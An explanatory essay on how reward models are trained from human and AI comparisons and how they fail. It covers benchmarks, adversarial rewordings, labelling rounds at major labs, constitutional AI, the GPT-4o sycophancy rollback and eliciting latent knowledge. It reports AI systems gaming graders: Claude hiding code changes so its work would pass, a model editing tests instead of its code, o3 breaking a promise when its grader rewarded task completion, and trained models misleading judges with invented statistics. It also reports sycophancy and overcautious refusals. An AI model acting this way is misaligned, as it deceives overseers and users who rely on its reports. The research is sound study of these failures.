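*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) tested reward models trained on several datasets on UltraFeedback and found two quantities that helped explain their accuracy. The first was the margin, the gap between a reward model's scores for winning and losing responses. The second was connectivity, a measure of how well the training comparisons cover those in the test. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF gave fairly large margins but poor connectivity, and models trained on them did worse than a model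 trained on SHP. SHP had the best connectivity of all the datasets, but UltraFeedback's own training set gave the highest accuracy because its margins were much larger.

This is roughly what the theory of coverage would predict, and it limits what a developer can gain by enlarging a fixed dataset. Adding more comparisons of the same kind helps less than adding ones that cover what the policy will later do. Examples of failure tend to be missing. *Position* (2026) tested reward models for robots, which ranked 72% to 77% of comparisons correctly on simple tasks such as picking up an object and placing it. The models gave too much weight to signs of progress, which went along with success in their training data, and too little to the bad behaviour that makes people reject an attempt. The paper proposes collecting more examples of failure. A developer can do that in advance for failures that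 are easy to imagine, while batched feedback also picks up failures nobody imagined, provided that the labellers can recognise them.

### What a benchmark score is worth

Developers usually compare reward models on public benchmarks, which are themselves fixed sets of comparisons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists several from 2024 and 2025, covering chat, safety, mathematics, code and several kinds of writing. Some benchmarks determine the correct answer by a checkable solution, others by a single person's choice, a majority vote or a count of upvotes. The paper excludes two of the older ones, RewardBench and PPE, from its tests to reduce the risk that the underlying model had already been trained on them.

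A newer benchmark, *RMGAP* (2026), holds correctness constant and varies style to test whether a reward model can follow the preferences of different people. The best of 24 current reward models chose correctly in 70% of pairs and found the best of several answers 49% of the time. On reasoning problems, where the styles differ more subtly, the best ordinary reward model scored 66% and 42% on these two tasks.

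A high score on one benchmark doesn't guarantee a high score on another dataset either. Skywork-Reward-V2 is a recent family of reward models whose developers used people and AI together to curate preference data on a large scale. According to *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), the version with 8 billion parameters scores 87.0 on RewardBench 2 but agrees with the labels in only 61.9% of Anthropic Harmless comparisons. Those labels are noisy, since models of the same size that Le and colleagues trained on that dataset reached only about 73%. But the Skywork model, one of the best public reward models, still scores around 11 points lower than they did.

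A reward model ultimately matters for the policy it produces, and the evidence on this is mixed. Lin and colleagues started from a small DPO-trained model and ran two more rounds of DPO, using either an ordinary or an implicit reward model to pick winners among new outputs. On AlpacaEval, a chatbot test, the win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the ordinary reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit one. The ordinary reward model, which produced the better policy, was also more accurate on unfamiliar data. Le and colleagues found something similar without training a policy. Llama reward models trained on HelpSteer3 with ANCHOR picked the best of four UltraFeedback answers 48.9% of the time, compared with 45.2% without it.

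In the creative writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues, by contrast, judges that were more accurate on held-out stories from their own dataset usually trained worse policies. Accuracy on unfamiliar answers probably predicts the trained policy's quality better, but two small comparisons can't establish that.

### Judging research

General knowledge should help a judge most on questions for which hardly anyone has collected comparisons. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests language models on one such question that matters for AI development itself, which is how to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The models judged the pairs directly, without a reward model being trained first. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark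 keeps only the 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference 60% of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would do so 77% of the time. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, and almost all the models were within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near 50% even though they were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

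Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. That implies it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when both proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it.

Baig and colleagues think future models could match the researchers. But the scores of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that this kind of judgement doesn't automatically improve as models get better at other things.

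The human judgements used as the standard are not very reliable either. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Discussion, and dropping the judgements they felt less sure of, raised this to 68%. A commenter on *TASTE* at the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, too little for a considered opinion. A large fixed dataset of first impressions on this question would have been mostly noise.

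### Rewordings that reverse a preference

The unfamiliar material in all these tests came from another dataset or another model and wasn't chosen to cause mistakes. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* tested material that was written to cause them. The experiment started with comparisons from Anthropic Harmless that a reward model got right, calculated which words in each answer most influenced the score, and asked GPT-4o to reword the answers at those points without changing their meaning. The process stopped when the reward model switched its preference or after 15 rounds.

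The larger Skywork model switched its preference in 41.0% of the comparisons it had got right, and a smaller one did so in 37.8%. In one example, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel better. One answer suggests breathing exercises for stress, and the other says it's glad that the user enjoys drinking. After rewording, the reward model preferred the second. However, the rewording may not have preserved the meaning perfectly. The reworded good answer begins with "Wow" and calls alcohol the user's "go-to", a breezy tone that a human labeller might also mark down.

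A cruder method also worked. It added a warning to the better answer that it might be harmful or misleading, and a sentence to the worse one saying that it was helpful and safe. This reversed 36% of the larger model's correct choices on Anthropic Harmless and 85% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. For example, the model correctly preferred August 2, 1776 as the date the Declaration of Independence was signed, but switched to July 4 when the sentences were added. A policy could learn to praise its own answers this way if that raised its score.

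The reward model can be partly repaired without new human labels. The researchers used examples of reversed preferences to train a small correction to its scores. On new Anthropic Harmless examples, the correction restored 81% of the choices that attached sentences had reversed, but only 21% of those reversed by rewording, where no single phrase causes the reversal. The model's score on RewardBench 2 barely changed.

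### Why a held-out test understates the problem

These rewordings came from a deliberate search, so an ordinary paraphrase would reverse far fewer preferences. But training a policy is also a search for high-scoring outputs, and some outputs score highly because the reward model is wrong about them. Zhao defines the reward-model generalization gap as the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on the outputs it learned from and how well it predicts them on the trained policy's outputs. A held-out test measures only the first.

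A flaw can be too rare for such a test to find and still take over the policy. Suppose the reward model overrates one output in 10,000 by a full point and scores all the others equally and correctly. A held-out test of 1,000 comparisons contains 2,000 outputs, so there is an 82% chance that it includes none of the overrated ones. The reward model would pass. But at $\beta = 0.1$, where an extra point makes an output about 22,000 times likelier, the best policy under the KL penalty would produce the overrated outputs

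$$\frac{0.0001 \times 22{,}026}{0.0001 \times 22{,}026 + 0.9999} \approx 69\%$$

of the time. A test ten times as large would probably include one or two of them, which would hardly change the measured accuracy.

Best-of-n sampling also selects outputs that the reward model overrates, but more slowly. If 1 in 10,000 samples is overrated and scores higher than everything else, the best of 100 samples will be an overrated one about 1% of the time, and the best of 10,000 will be about 63% of the time. The reward model and its held-out accuracy are the same in both cases.

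Testing a reward model on other datasets helps find broad weaknesses, such as a preference for long answers. But it samples outputs without regard to their scores, so it can miss rare flaws. Zhao recommends inspecting the outputs with extreme rewards during training, because such errors collect there. Those outputs don't exist until the policy produces them, so a test set collected in advance can't contain them.

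## What AI developers do in practice

Companies that train chatbots ran into the same problem with their own reward models, and those that published the most detail usually responded by buying new comparisons. Their papers from 2022 to 2024 describe when and why they did this and, in most cases, give label counts. Later documents provide much less detail.

### From one main dataset to weekly batches

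OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, came close to using a fixed dataset of human comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four outputs contains 6 comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the dataset had between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Most were of outputs from policies that had only learned to imitate written examples, and some were of outputs from policies already trained with RLHF.

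InstructGPT was a large improvement on GPT-3, the model it was built from. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some labellers' comparisons, the models predicted those labellers' preferences with 72.4% accuracy and other labellers' preferences with 69.6%. But the team didn't train a second version with more rounds of labelling, so nobody knows how much that would have improved InstructGPT.

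For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic collected human comparisons in three stages. Labellers first made 44,000 comparisons about helpfulness and 42,000 about harmfulness, all on outputs of the starting model. A reward model trained on these comparisons then picked the best of several outputs, usually 16, and labellers made another 54,000 comparisons on outputs chosen this way. In the last stage, which took about five weeks, labellers made 22,000 comparisons, about 14% of the total, on outputs from RLHF-trained policies that the team replaced roughly every week.

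The reward models became less reliable at high scores, which the team attributed to a shortage of high-scoring outputs in the data. The team had tested their reliability by splitting its early comparisons in half, training a reward model on each half, and training a policy against one of the two. The two reward models gave the policy similar scores until it had been trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the one used in training gave it higher scores than the other did. The KL penalty typically lowered the policy's score by less than a tenth of a point, which was too little to restrain the policy.

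Bai, Jones and colleagues also ran one of the few controlled tests of repeated collection with real people. They trained two policies with identical settings, one on 44,000 comparisons from the first stage and the other on the same number drawn equally from all three stages. Labellers clearly preferred the second policy, so the later comparisons must have been more useful. Fresh outputs are the most likely explanation, but the labellers also changed during the project, and the team thought their quality had probably improved. The test also doesn't isolate the benefit of weekly updates, because a third of the mixed dataset came from the middle stage, before labellers had seen any RLHF-trained policy.

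Meta then did the same on a much larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 1,418,091 comparisons, collected in 14 weekly batches while the company trained five RLHF versions of its chatbot. To counter distribution shift, the team gathered comparisons using the latest version before training the next. They also kept about 1.5 million older comparisons from public datasets, which did no measurable harm, in the hope of making the reward model harder to exploit.

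Meta collected comparisons for Llama 3 in six rounds. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) breaks them down by subject (82% were general English, 7% coding) but doesn't give the total number. Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, but used mainly the newest batches for DPO so that the data would resemble the current policy's outputs. Both choices are consistent with the experiments. Wolf and colleagues got their best reward models by pooling all rounds, and Tang and colleagues found that methods like DPO learn most from outputs the policy might currently produce.

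### Other reasons for new rounds

Two large companies kept paying for new comparisons, which suggests they found them worth the money. But this is weak evidence about distribution shift, because several things changed with each new batch. As Llama 3 improved, Meta gave its labellers feedback and had them write harder prompts in areas where the model lagged. Later batches therefore contained new prompts as well as new answers, and a developer could have collected many of those prompts in advance.

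Supply contracts with weekly deliveries also determine the pace of data collection. According to Lambert, buyers expect to discard more of the early batches because of quality problems, and a team that isn't ready may have to keep collecting comparisons of outputs from models it has little confidence in. He believes the comparisons should be of outputs from the model being trained or a closely related one, but acknowledges that the need for this is "not well documented". His evidence includes the many training stages in the Claude and Llama papers.

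A fixed dataset can go out of date even if the policy never changes, because developers sometimes change their minds about what they want and need new labels. For its harmlessness data, Anthropic asked labellers to provoke the assistant and then choose the *more harmful* of two replies. This was a good way to find bad behaviour, but it gave the reward model hardly any examples of a good reply to a harmful request. Refusing was the easiest way to score well, and at one point many of the policies recommended therapy to any user who expressed the slightest displeasure. More comparisons collected under the same instructions would probably not have helped much, and Bai, Jones and colleagues planned to ask labellers for the best reply instead.

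Some labeller errors also persisted across new batches of comparisons. Anthropic told its labellers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check many facts, and they often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. Clicking the links would have revealed this simple error.

### AI feedback as a compromise

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes repeated rounds of human labelling as effective but expensive and slow. Developers who use AI feedback still run repeated rounds but avoid most of the expense. People write instructions describing what they want, and a model uses them to compare as many outputs as the developer needs.

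The best-known version is constitutional AI, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, developed at Anthropic to replace human labels about harm. They wrote 16 principles. One asks which reply a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Training then had two stages:

1. A helpful but often harmful assistant answered prompts designed to provoke it. It then criticised its own answer according to a principle chosen at random, and rewrote it. The team repeated this several times per prompt and trained a new model to imitate the rewritten answers.
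2. The new model wrote two answers to each prompt. A labelling model read both, along with one of the principles, and gave the probability that each was the better answer. These probabilities replaced human choices in training the reward model, and reinforcement learning followed as usual.

The labelling model supplied 182,831 comparisons about harm. People still supplied the 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness.

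At a given level of helpfulness, human judges found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained entirely on human comparisons. The test was not quite fair to the one trained on human comparisons, because those comparisons dated from a period when labellers' choices rewarded evasive refusals, while the judges were told to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one. Developers could update the principles to match the new standard by editing a few sentences, but they couldn't update the old human labels that way. That is a real advantage of AI feedback, but it doesn't show that the model was a better judge than people working to the same standard.

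The first version of Constitutional AI used a fixed dataset. The labelling model made all its comparisons before reinforcement learning began, on outputs of the starting policy. Policies trained for too long showed overoptimization, becoming harsh toward users who sent harmful prompts or adding the same reassurance to most of their replies: "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai, Kadavath and colleagues suggested updating the reward model with new AI labels as the policy changed, which would automate the weekly updates Anthropic had been making with human labels. Guo and colleagues later tested AI feedback throughout training, with good results when the labelling model was much larger than the policy.

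New AI labels can reduce reward model error far more cheaply than new human labels. They don't correct the labelling model's own errors, which can occur because it misses a harm, misinterprets a principle, or follows incomplete principles. Using one model for every batch avoids disagreements between human labellers, but any bias in that model then affects the whole dataset.

With AI feedback, a model checks each new answer against written instructions. It will catch obvious faults, but it will miss hidden ones unless the instructions mention them or it already knows about them. A model with that knowledge would be a better judge than the original human labellers, so AI feedback could in principle reduce labeller error as well. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues hoped AI could help supervise very capable systems, provided that the supervising model becomes more capable along with the model being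 trained and keeps the goals that people intended. Their own model's criticisms were often inaccurate or exaggerated, although its rewritten answers were generally less harmful than the originals.

People also kept judging outputs. After seeing the harsh replies, the team rewrote some of the principles to discourage them. They also collected more than 18,000 human comparisons across 24 versions of their models to find out whether the training had worked. No set of principles written beforehand could have replaced those comparisons. The team warned that cheaper labels might tempt developers to release systems that people had hardly observed.

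For some tasks, developers can replace the judge with a test. Meta found that training its largest Llama 3 model on its own programming answers didn't help and could make it worse. The team then ran each program, showed the model any errors, and kept only the solutions that eventually passed. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and correct after revision. This produced roughly a million practice conversations without anyone judging the code. But the model also wrote many of the tests, and when a program failed one, it could change the test instead of the program, so passing was good evidence that a solution worked but not proof.

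### What developers now disclose

Lambert writes that outsiders don't know the balance between human and AI comparisons in the latest models. As of 2026, he knows of no open model whose developer has released both all its human comparisons and the methods for collecting them. Many teams new to RLHF skip human comparisons and use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model. Where companies still pay people, much of the work is now writing prompts and difficult tasks instead of comparing answers.

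Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, shows that the company still uses human comparisons. It lists "preference selection" among the jobs of workers hired through outside platforms, along with safety evaluation and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. It also says that training after the initial stage aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, a public document much longer than the original 16 principles. Its description of the training process doesn't give the number of comparisons or rounds, or say how many labels came from humans and how many from AI. The card also doesn't mention rubrics, the lists of marking criteria that developers can give to an AI grader. *Behold Mythos!* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed "training data and methods" among the things Anthropic had not disclosed about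 the previous models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.

User feedback is another possible source. In its online summaries of recent models, Anthropic (2026) says that the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include feedback and bug reports from users, and other data they have agreed to share. It doesn't say how much of this data it uses, or whether any of it trains a reward model.

According to the same summaries, Claude hid code changes from the automated grader during some training exercises so that its work would pass. The grader couldn't see the changes, even though it was judging the policy's current outputs rather than old data. Anthropic later showed records of these sessions to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and asked for a summary of the work, without asking about the changes. The model mentioned them 96.2% of the time. This is encouraging, but it measures whether a model will report the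 deception afterwards, not whether the grader will catch it during training.

OpenAI has described its system in somewhat more detail because of a failure involving sycophancy. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with reward signals "from a variety of sources". These signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The company doesn't say how much weight each signal has or which of them come from people. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, each with new training, so it had many opportunities to add feedback.

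### When users' ratings made ChatGPT worse

One of these updates reached all ChatGPT users on April 25, 2025, and made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version for everyone, which took about a day.

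The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings probably made the model more agreeable. In a statement released a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

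User ratings have close to ideal coverage. They come from the product's own users and concern the answers it currently gives, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. A reward model that predicted these ratings perfectly would still have favoured flattery, because the error was in the ratings. Lambert, inspired by the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, asks whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. Someone who has just shared an opinion may be a poor judge of whether the reply was too agreeable. A separate labeller could avoid this problem, but in Meta's and Anthropic's projects the same person usually did both jobs.

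The episode doesn't prove that the ratings alone were responsible, because the update also added newer data and changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, and calls its explanation an early assessment. It didn't publish an experiment that removed only the ratings. It's also unclear from the two statements how new the signal was, since the first describes users' ratings as a normal part of teaching the models. Because OpenAI doesn't say what the main reward signal consisted of, the episode isn't evidence that older or more careful human comparisons would have done better.

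The ratings misled OpenAI again when it was deciding whether to release the update. Ratings and usage from a small group of users suggested that they liked the new version. The company's automated tests also looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. A few expert testers who spent time talking to the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. These testers were also giving fresh human feedback on the latest policy, but they were judging how the model ought to behave rather than whether a particular answer had pleased them. OpenAI has since said that it will let such concerns block a launch even when user ratings and usage look good.

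## Whether past human judgements can guide a system that exceeds its judges

OpenAI's expert testers could sense that something was off about the flattering update because people can recognise flattery once they look for it. A system that outperforms its testers at nearly everything could go wrong in ways that none of them would notice, even if they looked. This makes a fixed dataset more attractive, because people could record their preferences now, while they still understand what they are judging.

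### Writing the judgements in advance

The comparisons that trained InstructGPT were about a model with limited abilities. In *Idea* (2022), a LessWrong post, Quintin Pope proposed that people write scenarios about a far more capable AI, describe several things it might do in each, and rank them. In a good option, the AI might explain its plan and the likely consequences, or stay honest even when that annoys people. In a bad one, it might describe its plan in technically correct but misleading terms, or manipulate its operators. Pope expected the writing to be slow and possibly very boring, so he suggested running it as a forum game in which players choose the AI's actions and a quest master describes what happens next. He wanted to start early because he thought it would probably be too late once the need became clear.

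Pope's claim was modest. He thought that training on human rankings might work for somewhat superhuman systems but not for vastly superhuman ones.

The proposal's one real strength is that a misleading plan can't fool the people ranking the options. Whoever writes a scenario decides what is true in it, so the rankers know which plan is misleading. Real plans don come with that information. A reward model trained on these scenarios could learn that misleading people is bad and still fail to detect that a real plan is misleading.

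A commenter on the post objected that people who role-play a superintelligent AI draw their scenarios from a very different distribution than the one a real system would face, so the problem of generalisation remains. For example, a person can write "the AI designs a new vaccine" but can't supply the design itself. Another commenter, who worked on similar datasets at OpenAI, thought such datasets would help with some risks and not others, and advised building a tiny version first.

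Later work suggests that written examples can at least shape an AI's habits. *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise*, a forum survey, describes a paper in which pretraining language models on accounts of AI behaving well greatly reduced misaligned behaviour, and the effect lasted through later training. That is good evidence for writing such accounts, but it doesn't show that a model trained on them could judge a plan that the people who wrote them wouldn't have understood.

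### Predicting a committee instead of convening it

A more ambitious argument is that a sufficiently capable AI won't need new judgements because it can predict them. Charlie Steiner made this argument in a comment on a forum post that shares its title with *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), a paper on combining human and AI ratings to check facts. He pointed out that a committee reviewing an AI's proposal is a physical system, so an AI good at predicting physical systems could predict the committee's decision. If the prediction were accurate, the AI could use it as feedback without the committee having to meet. Steiner thought this might even be safer, since an AI can manipulate a real committee more easily than a predicted one.

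In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a participant in early RLHF work made a simpler version of the point, suggesting that future models might predict human judgements so well without special training that developers could use the predictions instead of collecting new data.

Bridgers, replying to Steiner on behalf of her co-authors, argued that people are by definition the source of information about human values, so an action that nobody would endorse even under the best conditions can't be aligned with those values. The post also says that values keep changing, and that an AI is unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without consulting them. Bridgers imagined people debating a series of questions, an AI drafting a constitution from their answers, and the same people reviewing the draft. Their objections would reveal values the AI had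 missed.

Steiner agreed that people are the source of the information but doubted that better procedures would make them reliable judges. People's conclusions can depend on how someone frames an argument or on what they happen to have read. He would rather have an AI learn a notion of human values that allows for inconsistency and disagreement.

Changing values are a smaller problem than they seem, because Steiner's predictor takes the date of the meeting as an input, so an accurate predictor would account for the change. But a developer needs some reason to believe the predictor is accurate, and the only direct test is to hold some of the meetings. If 300 real decisions on randomly chosen proposals all matched the predictions, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such predictions are wrong. The developer would need to repeat the test whenever the AI began to make different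 kinds of proposals. The argument therefore supports asking people much less often, but not stopping altogether.

Even a perfect prediction of the committee's judgement will include the committee's mistakes. If a proposal would fool the real members, an accurate prediction will be that they approve of it. In the notation used for the soup, the predictor makes $\hat r - h$ zero but leaves $h - r^*$ unchanged. Steiner himself has written that researchers don't have a great grasp of how to use human feedback to make models generalise to situations that people can't navigate.

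### Two models that fit the same labels

A developer wants a superintelligent system to report what is true, so that people can decide what they want. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain in *Eliciting latent knowledge* why human labels might fail to produce such a report. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. It considers many complicated sequences of actions, predicts what the camera will show after each, and picks one whose result looks good to people. Some sequences replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the picture correctly, the AI has to take the tampering into account, so the information must be somewhere inside it.

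The developers therefore train a second part of the network, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They use scenes simple enough for people to label with confidence, and hope that the reporter will also answer correctly about scenes that people can't follow. Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe two reporters that this training could produce. The "direct translator" converts the network's own information into an answer. The "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would conclude. The two give the same answers wherever people are right.

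If each reporter gives 99% probability to its own answer, its loss is 0.01 on each label that matches the answer and 4.6 on each one that doesn't.

| Labels used in training | Loss of the direct translator | Loss of the human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 simple scenes, all labelled correctly | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| The same scenes, but labellers are fooled in 10 | 56.0 | 10.1 |
| 1,000 correct labels, plus 100 new scenes in which a fake diamond fools the labellers | 470.6 | 11.1 |

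With perfect labels, both reporters fit the training data equally well. Ten predictable mistakes in the labels are enough to make the simulator fit better. The last row shows what ongoing feedback would add once the vault's AI has found a plan that fools people. The fresh labels fully cover the AI's current behaviour, but the fooled labellers penalise the reporter that says the diamond is gone.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove general versions of the first two rows. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every model that performs as well as possible on that training objective simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator, provided that the training method does not favor some equally good models over others.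 In one of their examples, a model learns from an engineer's labels whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the model may have learned to predict the engineer's labels, and the difference will appear only on bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

The word "impossibility" in the title could mislead, because the second theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty without showing that dishonesty is likely. Real training is more likely to produce some solutions than others, and Christiano, Cotra and Xu found it plausible at first sight that translating the network's own information would be the most natural way to answer. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that researchers can find signs of truth in a model's internal activations without using labels. A model may therefore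 have knowledge that it doesn't yet reliably report.

Researchers have looked for ways to make training prefer the translator. One idea in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the network's internal state, because a simulator's answers depend only on what people can see. But a simulator could pass this test by using the internal state to choose randomly among answers that fit the video. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training the model under oversight of varying quality, telling it how good the oversight is, and then asking it at deployment for the behaviour an ideal evaluator would want. No such evaluator labelled any of the data, so the method relies on the model extrapolating beyond its best judges.

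### People as judges of persuasive answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether real training produces outputs that fool people, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, answered a two-choice question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task. The judges didn't know which outputs were which, and they earned more for correct verdicts. For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question. For the programs, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per question and could run their own tests.

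The team used three sources of reward. For the passages, one reward model was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, made without a time limit, and another on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. The programming task had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests.

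| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

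RLHF barely made the outputs more correct in any of the three cases, even though people approved of them more often. In the first case, the judges ended up less accurate than a coin toss. The judges hadn't reduced their effort, as the students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model supported its wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Its wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test a judge wrote. One such program passed only 27% of the task's full tests, while the model's attempt before RLHF passed 58% but failed the judge's first test.

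The time limits matter because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people can't read properly in three minutes. With an hour per question, the readers would surely have caught more errors. Still, a time-limited reader is a reasonable stand-in for a judge who can't check everything, and no amount of extra time would let people fully check a superintelligent system's work.

The more serious doubt is about the training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found what they call major bugs. These made the setup unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task. After they fixed the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. In a forum version from December 2025, they say their evidence is "not comprehensive".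 They also point out that standard training uses feedback from hired annotators, which differs in important ways from user feedback.

The study by Wen and colleagues is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. But the critique is about how the models came to write persuasive wrong answers, and it gives no reason to doubt that people accepted them. The choice between fixed and ongoing feedback depends on that acceptance. All three reward sources stayed fixed during training, but if the team had then collected new labels from the same judges, the judges would have approved about two thirds of the wrong answers about passages. A reward model trained on those labels would have learned to score such answers highly.

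*Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes a similar pattern but doesn't measure whether anyone was deceived. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48% over the starting model. In a marketplace setting, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

### Learning what the grader rewards

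The human simulator is a thought experiment, but researchers have measured something close to it in a commercial model's training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They asked whether the model was learning to do what its developers intended or what its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, would reward. Ordinary tests can't distinguish the two when the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

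The team therefore changed what the model believed about the grader. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards double quotation marks in code, while OpenAI's leaders prefer single ones. In another copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. Since neither style is better, a model that follows the grader in both cases probably does so because of what it thinks the grader rewards. The documents never described how an AI responds, so the model couldn't copy the behaviour from them.

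Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders or an invented European law. The results changed much less when the documents set two of those three against each other. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two, and the team doesn't know why.

Another experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

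| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended on what it believed about the grader, although anyone who saw only the last figure would conclude that it was the most honest version. The same pattern appeared in a second test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify records.

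The grader in these documents was a program, and the team tested unfinished versions of o3 rather than the released model. The change might also have occurred because later versions absorb documents better, although Højmark and colleagues checked several such explanations and none accounted for it. The result matters here because a reward model trained on human comparisons is also a grader. The team warns that more varied training examples may not remove the tendency, because a model that correctly predicts its grader's judgements earns full reward on those examples too. Fresh human labels have the same weakness when the labellers' mistakes are predictable.

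### Goals that a program can check

Some superhuman work needs no human judge. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Crowd workers could only have guessed which of two drafts was better, and even an expert reading one line per second without stopping would have needed more than six months. The Lean and Mathlib communities announced the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that the proof was correct.

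A developer can use a proof checker like Lean as the reward. It needs no human comparisons, old or new, and the policy can't raise its score by making a wrong proof more persuasive. People still have to confirm that the formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis, but that statement is far shorter than the proof.

Wen and colleagues found the same advantage on a small scale. Models trained on the true measure of correctness instead of a substitute got better at the tasks, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. For programs, the true measure was a full set of tests, 34 per problem on average. Tests are a weaker check than Lean, since a program can pass them all and still contain a bug. Forecasts can also be checked, but only after the event, which may be too late if the forecast is about whether a plan will cause a disaster.

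Developers turned to human comparisons for many goals that no program can check. A program can't establish whether a summary is fair, whether advice suits the person who asked for it, or whether a research proposal is worth funding. It can't establish whether a model is honest either, because developers can't directly observe what a model believes. A program might be able to verify many steps in a superintelligent system's plan for an economy, or for training its successor, but people would still have to decide whether they wanted the result, which would require understanding it.

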